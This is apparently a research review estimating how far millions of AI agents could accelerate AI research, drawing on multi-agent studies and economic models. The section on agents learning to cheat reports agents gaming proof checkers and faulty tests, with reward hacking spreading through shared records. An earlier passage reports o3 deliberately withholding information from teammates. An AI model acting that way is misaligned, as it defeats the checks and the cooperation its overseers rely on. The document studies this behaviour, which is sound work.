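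All these experiments used pairs of small models, and the gains in accuracy are far smaller than the thousandfold differences in capacity. The savings in time are more impressive and could matter to millions of copies that consult each other constantly. But without text messages, developers would lose a readable record they can use to find mistakes or check what agents are doing. Liu recommends keeping text wherever people need to oversee the work.

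### Networks that differ and weights that stay fixed

Averaging works only if a given weight does the same job in every network. This is not normally true of two models trained separately, even if their designs are identical, so averaging them usually produces nonsense. A company that runs millions of copies of one model doesn't have this problem. To pass skills between different models, developers can train one on the other's outputs, which is close to how Hinton describes human teaching. This is still much faster than school because a model can write millions of worked examples in a day. Rivals can use the same method to copy some of a leading model's abilities.

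A more damaging objection is that a model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so deployed copies have no updates to average. Users may work with the same weights for months, like those of the imaginary coding assistant in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Hinton's argument is about how models learn in training, and it applies to deployed copies only when the developer collects their experience and trains on it.

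Developers can do that as far as their customers allow, but it takes time. If a company releases a new version every three months, what a copy learns on the first day will take three months to reach the others through the weights, even though the link could carry it in 40 seconds.

Another reply is that notes may be good enough. *When Memories Get Good* points out that models already summarize earlier text for themselves when they run out of room for it, and that AI companies have good reason to train them to do it better. On this view, ordinary improvements in memory would make learning on the job quite useful during 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that methods for updating a model's weights may be closer than most people assume, provided they work at larger scale.

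### Learning on the job by late 2026

Continual learning means adding knowledge over time without losing earlier knowledge. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that older skills rely on. *Continual Learning in Transition*, an August 2026 survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, describes tests on models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which forgetting got worse as the models got larger. In other tests, training on a series of new tasks also weakened a model's safety training.

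This forgetting can be reduced. Mixing a little of the old data into the new kept the losses close to negligible in models with up to 10 billion weights. Training a model on its own attempts at a task tends to cause less forgetting than training it on examples from elsewhere, and some of what seems forgotten can be recovered. But Hou and colleagues also found that research was moving away from changing the weights, towards memory files, libraries of reusable skills and working rules that an agent revises as it goes.

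*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested agents that learn by carrying notes and skills from one task to another while their weights stay fixed. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job, with later assignments drawing on experience from earlier ones. An agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise each failed assignment once after getting feedback. Across all 17 systems, the feedback and second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

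These scores don't measure learning alone, because an agent that lacks the skill for the first assignment never reaches the four above it. But they suggest that in late 2026 leading agents could not reliably learn a job the way a competent new employee does. Until they can, deployed copies will mostly share information as text.

### How teams of agents perform

Sharing text works best when the agents can divide the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total compute as a single agent. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39%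 to 70% worse.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. Extra agents tended to hurt on tasks that a single agent already got right more than 45% of the time. These patterns leave most of the variation unexplained, but they correctly identified the best type of team in 87% of new cases. Total compute was fixed, so each agent in a team had less of it than an agent working alone. The results are therefore a good guide to whether a developer should split a fixed compute budget among agents, but they don't show that adding more copies with their own compute makes a team worse.

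Searching for security flaws is another job that divides well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum while they looked for flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Still, the group chose where to look, built its own tools and specialised, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

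Far larger teams could share work that divides this well. For example, if 1,000 agents each spent 20 hours on separate parts of a DNA database, they would put in 20,000 hours in less than a day. One person working full time would need about ten years to put in as many hours. Someone would then have to check whether anything the agents found was real and new.

Teams do much worse when they have to combine what each member knows. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, split the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents, all running the same model. The agents could send messages or share files, and they had to agree on the right answer. The researchers measured the cost of coordination as

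1 − (team's success rate ÷ success rate of one agent with all the data).

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, teams of two agents lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's performance. Teams of fifty lost 80% to 100% on the two harder groups of problems. The agents usually exchanged plenty of information but failed to combine it. No team of 50 or more succeeded on the hardest problems, although their answers scored 8% to 16% on a measure that gives partial credit.

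All three models in this test came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts did better than even the Mythos 5 groups, choosing correctly nearly every time. The results suggest that better models can close much of the gap between a group and a single agent that has all the facts.

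Progress was also uneven when Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together for 12 hours. Two older models proposed hundreds of changes that conflicted with each other and never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted, though all the models produced bad games.

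*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of 1 to 32 agents built web applications using Kimi K2, a 2025 model. It calls about eight agents the most efficient team size because tokens per agent were lowest there. But tokens per agent can fall simply because more agents are splitting the same job, even if the application is no better for it. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest. The study shows that coordination overhead grows with team size, but it does not show that eight is the best number.

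Agents may also fail to share information when they lose nothing by sharing it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten agents each held information that the others needed and were told to maximise the group's revenue. They could request and send as much as they liked without penalty. Groups using OpenAI's o3, from 2025, completed 17% of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

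To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues had software answer every request automatically, and o3's score rose to 95%. This suggests that o3 knew how to play but was withholding information, and in its private reasoning it often described doing so deliberately. When software instead made all the requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%. That result is harder to interpret, but the number of messages may have overwhelmed some models. A small reward for sharing helped the models that had been withholding information, so withholding looks more like a flaw in training than a permanent limit on AI teams.

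A forecaster who starts with 20 million AI researchers should therefore ask what they would be working on. The full number may be nearly right for searches through databases or code, where each agent can work alone and someone can check the results. Evidence from 2025 models suggests heavy losses in teams of only 50 when every part of the work depends on the others, and there is no sound way to extrapolate from such teams to millions. One way to limit the losses is to give a single copy the problem and all the relevant information, as long as it fits.

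### The same blind spots

Identical weights make copies easy to update, but they also lead copies to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy gets 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong and five copies vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 0.9% of the questions. If half of each copy's errors come from blind spots that all the copies share, the majority is wrong on 5.1%, and adding more voters can't bring that below 5%.

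Anthropic found cases of copies making similar choices. When 30 agents started working on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a group told to build something impressive, more than half chose either a compiler that can compile itself or a program that simulates rays of light, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all tried to get their jobs through by sending requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

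Giving agents different information and instructions should make them behave less alike, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments. A developer can also mix different models, but their weights then won't match, so they can't be averaged. Tests that don't rely on a model's judgement also help, such as checking whether a program runs. Sharing a fault has an advantage too, because a developer who finds and corrects it once can apply the correction to every copy.

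### When agents learn to cheat from each other

A channel that spreads useful methods will also spread bad ones. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents writing computer-checked mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true, and the checker accepted the result. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the trick. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

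*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) describes 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructions not to cheat. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

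Catching cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Approval clearly made a difference, since agents copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted. But agents could still see a working method in the rejected code, so removing rejected cheats from a shared library would be better than labeling them.

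Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In a separate experiment, new agents that took over with only the notes of a predecessor that had seen a cheat were hardly more likely to cheat than those whose predecessor had never seen one.

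How easily cheating spreads depends heavily on the model. The network experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the paper cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

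## Estimating how much faster research goes with far more workers

If a company with a few thousand researchers gained a few million AI workers, it would have roughly a thousand times as much research labour. Its research would speed up by much less, because some steps have to wait for others, large groups duplicate work, experiments need compute, and some tasks may still need people. Suppose for now that the workforce grows only once, so the AI workers' discoveries don't enlarge it again. Even then, published models give speedups ranging from almost nothing to more than a hundredfold.

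### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job gets when it is divided among processors, applies to research too. If a ten-week project consists of nine weeks of reading, programming and analysis and a one-week experiment that nobody can shorten, even unlimited AI workers can finish it at most ten times as fast.

When AI can speed up only a small share of the work, even excellent AI helps very little. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that making 40% of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 65%. When the share is close to 100%, small differences in it matter a lot. With a thousand times the labour, raising the share from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from about 10-fold to 91-fold, and nobody knows the share for AI research that precisely.

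The law also assumes that people keep working the same way, and Duraisamy concedes that this makes the calculation simplistic. If analysis took almost no time, researchers could do much more of it before choosing an experiment. They could then run a smaller experiment, or stop early if the first results looked bad. If this cut the week of waiting to a day, the ten-week project would go 70 times as fast instead of ten times.

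Training runs are probably harder to shorten. Chan and colleagues consider them the most significant bottleneck in AI research because they can take three months or more. A company can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, but it is unclear how far that can go.

### How many researchers can work at once

Economists often represent the losses from crowding by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ (lambda):

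rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers make a thousand times as much progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, which gives 178 times as much progress. A more pessimistic value of 0.4 gives only 16 times as much.

Historical data do not settle the value of λ. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40. Taken literally, this means that a thousand times as many researchers would make 16,000 times the progress, which is hard to believe. The estimates come from a period when compute was also growing quickly, so they may credit researchers with progress that came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such formulas only on growth of a few percent a year. λ may also fall as the workforce grows because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence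 Explosion* points out, AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide and be left with the others.

Phil Trammell (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. With any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks is implausible. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many goods by duplicating what it already does. But if two research teams do the same work, the second team's paper adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

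Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the project, the factory's productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later. The engineers have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, and they will probably need several rounds. An accurate simulation of the production line would let many of them test ideas at the same time, so better tools raise the number of engineers the factory can use. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and proposes that

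effective research labour = the smaller of (labour available, labour that current tools can put to use).

Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and tools that could keep 50,000 usefully busy. If it gains two million AI workers, its labour grows a thousandfold, but its effective labour grows only 25-fold. The other 1.95 million workers add nothing until the tools improve.

In AI research, Trammell sees two sources of this limit. One is that some of the calculations in an experiment have to happen in order, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but not finish any of them sooner. The other is coordination, since a million researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Trying everything at once is impossible, because a model with ten trillion weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each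 weight can only be 0 or 1, and no computer could store them all.

What happens after the initial jump depends on how quickly the tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the limit never matters and the standard forecasts stand.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, progress can still explode, but it takes longer.
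- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of human researchers because that number grew slowly. AI workers could arrive much faster, but they may also be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can use each other's code and experiment logs without years of training, and they presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Too little variety in their thinking could still slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of one model are currently much less varied than a human team, though developers might eventually make a team of AIs more varied than any human team.

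Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. That is plausible, but the new limit could be 50,000 or 50 million. Teams of only 50 agents had heavy losses when every part of a problem depended on the others, which suggests that coordination is still a serious difficulty.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Fixing the time separates the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a field advances. But experiments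 on NanoGPT are small and quick, so that size could be considerably smaller for research on the largest models.

### More workers but no more experiments

AI researchers have to test most of their ideas, and tests use compute. How much extra labour helps when compute is fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which describes how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use this formula for two inputs, here with equal weights:

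speed of research = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, both as multiples of what the company has today. If labour rises to 100 and compute stays at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1 and a speed of

1 ÷ (½ × 1/100 + ½) = 1.98.

Research therefore goes about twice as fast. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, which is 10. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and the speed is (½ × 10 + ½)², or about 30.

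| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, research speed has a maximum, however many workers are added. At 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work can be sped up.

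The equal weights are only a convenient assumption. If companies choose their inputs sensibly, the weight on each should be close to its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on labour and an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research 4.6-fold instead of 10-fold.

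AI workers also run on chips that could have run experiments. If a company gave up half its experiments to get 100 times the labour, and the two had equal weights, its research would go seven times as fast at an elasticity of 1 but no faster than before at an elasticity of 0.5.

AI companies can badly need the researchers they have and still gain little from many more. With a low elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, but multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster. This weakens a common argument for large gains, which is that progress would slow dramatically with ten times fewer researchers, so ten times more should speed it up dramatically. Chan and colleagues offer a version of that argument.

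### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to work out the elasticity from what AI companies buy. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per employee. How much more depends on how well compute can replace people:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

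The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They found a slope of 2.58, so when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold. If that is right, compute is hardly a bottleneck. With equal weights, 100 times the labour would make research about 35 times as fast.

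However, as models get larger, useful experiments on them may have to get larger too. In another version of the model, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They calculated this number by dividing the company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

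The models disagree because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Over these years, wages made up a falling share of companies' research spending. Each calculation was getting much cheaper relative to staff, which suggests that companies were replacing people with compute. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, because AI models were growing so quickly. Since companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they got more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

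It isn't obvious which version is right. The data on compute are somewhat better than the data on experiments. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the companies' models should not have changed the result, and it changed the result completely.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio never changed, using the wrong one would not affect the results, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. If it did change, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could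 be wrong. Their estimate for experiments is more vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, perhaps using AI workers instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

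Managers may not be able to estimate the speedup precisely enough. With equal weights, doubling labour alone speeds up research by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2. Few managers could tell these apart, yet with 100 times the labour, the same elasticities make research about 2, 10 and 30 times as fast. An experiment would have to increase labour far more than twofold to be much use to a forecaster.

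### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Sceptics often use an elasticity of substitution estimated elsewhere in the economy. For example, economists have estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would limit the research speed-up to five or six times. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson notes that such estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, implying maximum speed-ups of 2 to 100 times, and argues that they are a poor guide to AI research.

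Economists usually get these numbers by observing what happens when the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, but a forecast for AI has to extrapolate to factors of thousands. Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Long-run estimates tend to be higher, because companies have time to reorganise to make better use of whatever they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, since they would have to test which new ways of working succeed, and some of those tests would need compute too.

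The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them better or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, the maximum speed must be at least six times the current speed, and with equal weights the elasticity must be at least 0.72, though both bounds rely on the guesses of only eight people.

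Davidson's more important point is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that better algorithms also make the leading models bigger or more capable, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, at which a growing workforce could have done so.

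Davidson also considers a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour. They could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop bad ones early, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. This comes close to assuming the answer, since sceptics dispute the maximum speed itself, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could insist that it is low. Finally, he argues that AI can improve by several routes, including better data and better tools for existing models, and that a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to hold back progress.

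Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. At equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would then make research 6 to 10 times as fast, and a thousandfold increase 10 to 32 times. With 100,000 times the labour, the range widens to 20 to 316 times. On this view, compute would do little to slow the early stages of an acceleration but could well stop the later ones.

METR (2026), a note that shares two authors with Cunningham and colleagues' paper, takes a similarly open position. It discusses possible shortages of data, training compute and experiment compute, and does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. Davidson's range seems a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but it is one person's judgement, and one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates lies far below it.

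### Tasks that AI does badly

AI workers are much better at some parts of research than at others, so a thousand times the labour would not be available for every task. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a large set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it takes over, how good it is at them, and how much poor performance at one task limits overall progress.

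For the last of these, Jones mostly uses the harmonic mean, the kind of average behind Amdahl's law, in which the lowest values count most. The main example assumes that machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending and people for two thirds. If machines then become infinitely good at everything they do, and people still have to do a fraction h of their present tasks, the maximum speed is

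1 ÷ (⅔ × h)².

If machines take over none of the human tasks, h is 1 and research goes only 2.25 times as fast, however capable the machines become. If they take over a quarter of the tasks, it goes 4 times as fast, and if they take over 90%, 225 times. For research to go ten times as fast, they have to take over slightly more than half. Making AI better at what it already does therefore speeds up research much less than extending it to new tasks.

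Jones's figure of 225 combines the speedup predicted by Amdahl's law with the effect of spending more on the remaining human tasks. Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 10 when 90% of the work becomes instant. In Jones's example, the remaining tasks had accounted for a fifteenth of all spending, so by the same law, removing everything else makes research 15 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on those tasks, 15 times as much as before, and Jones assumes this gets them done 15 times as fast. Multiplying the two speedups gives 225. Whether this is realistic depends on Trammell's question of how many people can usefully work on one task. For example, ten chemists can run ten reactions at once, but they can't make a single reaction finish in a tenth of the time.

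Some evidence suggests that bottlenecks are this strong. Jones cites a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found that the harmonic mean was roughly right for the median field. But that study looked at differences between people in research teams, not at machines. Jones also points out that a computer can finish in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

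The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a related argument about the whole economy. They describe production as a chain of tasks in which the weak links determine most of the result, so automating many tasks adds little until the rest improve too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research. If AI is too slow to take over the essential tasks that people still do, growth cannot take off, however fast the automated tasks become. More capable models raise the limit by doing more kinds of task, while cheaper ones supply the extra workers needed to get close to it. Millions of copies of a model that can do 90% of the work are therefore not much better than thousands.

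Weak links limit a given generation of AI, but the next generation may be able to do the tasks that held it back. Weak links also matter more in some fields than in others. Benjamin Jones expects that very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly. AI research is closer to software design because it is mostly digital, but it also depends on large experiments.

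### What happened when programmers got faster

Software companies are a useful test because AI has sped up coding much more than the steps that follow. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads and approves before it becomes part of the product.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the company's total rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

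Reviewers could not have kept up if every pull request had still needed the same human attention. Instead, the company let automated review replace some of the human review, and people approved more changes without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Quality did not obviously fall, since the number of changes later reversed grew more slowly than the number made, although reversals only reflect mistakes that somebody noticed.

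The study is evidence against treating a bottleneck as fixed, because the company found a way around this one within about a year, partly by checking less. An AI company could also check its research results less, but a mistake that gets into a three-month training run may be much more expensive than a faulty change to a website.

In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of code. Some companies have removed human review altogether. StrongDM, for example, instructs its AI agents that people must not review code.

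Pull requests are also a poor measure of finished work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a software vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer. These teams may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference AI caused.

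Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found an even larger gap. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Amdahl's law can reproduce these numbers if coding makes up about 36% of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%.

That calculation is rough. The highest increase in activity may not come from the same developers as the average increase in releases, and AI may write more code than a person would for the same feature. Companies may also find ways to speed up planning, testing and approval, as the company with 802 developers did with review. But forecasting releases from coding activity would have overestimated the increase by a factor of up to six.

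## Working out whether faster progress would feed on itself

If AI workers found ways to run themselves on less compute, more of them could run on the same chips, and the larger workforce could look for further improvements. Each round of improvements would come sooner than the last only if the workforce grew fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them.

### The feedback equation

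Chan and colleagues model this with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

rate of improvement = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the effective workforce, and λ measures, as before, how strongly progress responds to more researchers. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

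growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate. Most fields have avoided such a slowdown by hiring more researchers.

Once AI does all the research, the workforce depends on the software. Suppose A measures how efficiently models run. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so E doubles too. Since E is now proportional to A,

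growth rate of A ∝ A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β).

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that r = λ/β is above 1. Growth stays at a constant percentage rate if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, uses r for 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. Both quantities are above 1 in the same cases, but their values can be very different. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3.

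The equation works best when A measures the cost of running a model. If A measures the cost of training instead, progress brings better researchers as well as more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

### Seventeen months or six years

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling takes 76% as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software halves the compute needed for training. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

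4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then r is 0.8. Each doubling takes 2^0.2 times as long as the one before, or about 15% longer.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.8, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Sixth doubling | 1.2 months | 9.0 months |
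| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 75 months |
| Growth rate afterwards | 11 times the initial rate | 0.29 times the initial rate |

Software ends up 512 times as good in both columns, but it takes more than six years in the second.

Both columns start at today's pace, so they leave out the initial jump in speed when millions of AI workers join a few thousand people. If the jump made research ten times as fast, the first doubling would take two weeks, and every later doubling would also take a tenth as long as in the table. With the lower λ, progress would then slow, but it would take about 27 months to fall back to today's pace. By then software would have improved 100,000-fold, compared with about 65-fold if today's pace had continued. So progress could be extremely fast for two years even with an r below 1, which rules out continuing acceleration.

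### Where the estimates of r come from

History can tell us something about r because of a convenient property of the equation. If software improves at a constant percentage rate, E^λ must be growing exactly as fast as A^β, and therefore

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort.

If software quality doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

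In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each subfield, and software progress by using earlier estimates of how much the compute needed for the same performance fell each year. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would slow down.

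A count of papers leaves out much of what AI companies do, so Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put annual growth at 1.3 for spending on compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. These rates are in natural logarithms, so 1.1 means a threefold gain each year. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year. Dividing software growth by effort growth then gives r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96.

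That result depends on how fast software was improving. A doubling every 4.5 months, as in the 17-month example, is more than sixfold a year, and using that rate in the OpenAI calculation raises r to 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training leading models, to tenfold a year for the whole process. These would give values of r from 0.8 to 2.0, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

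### The trouble with a lambda of 1.40

In the standard theory, λ can't be above 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r is 0.99. Each doubling then takes 0.7% longer than the last, so the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example disappears.

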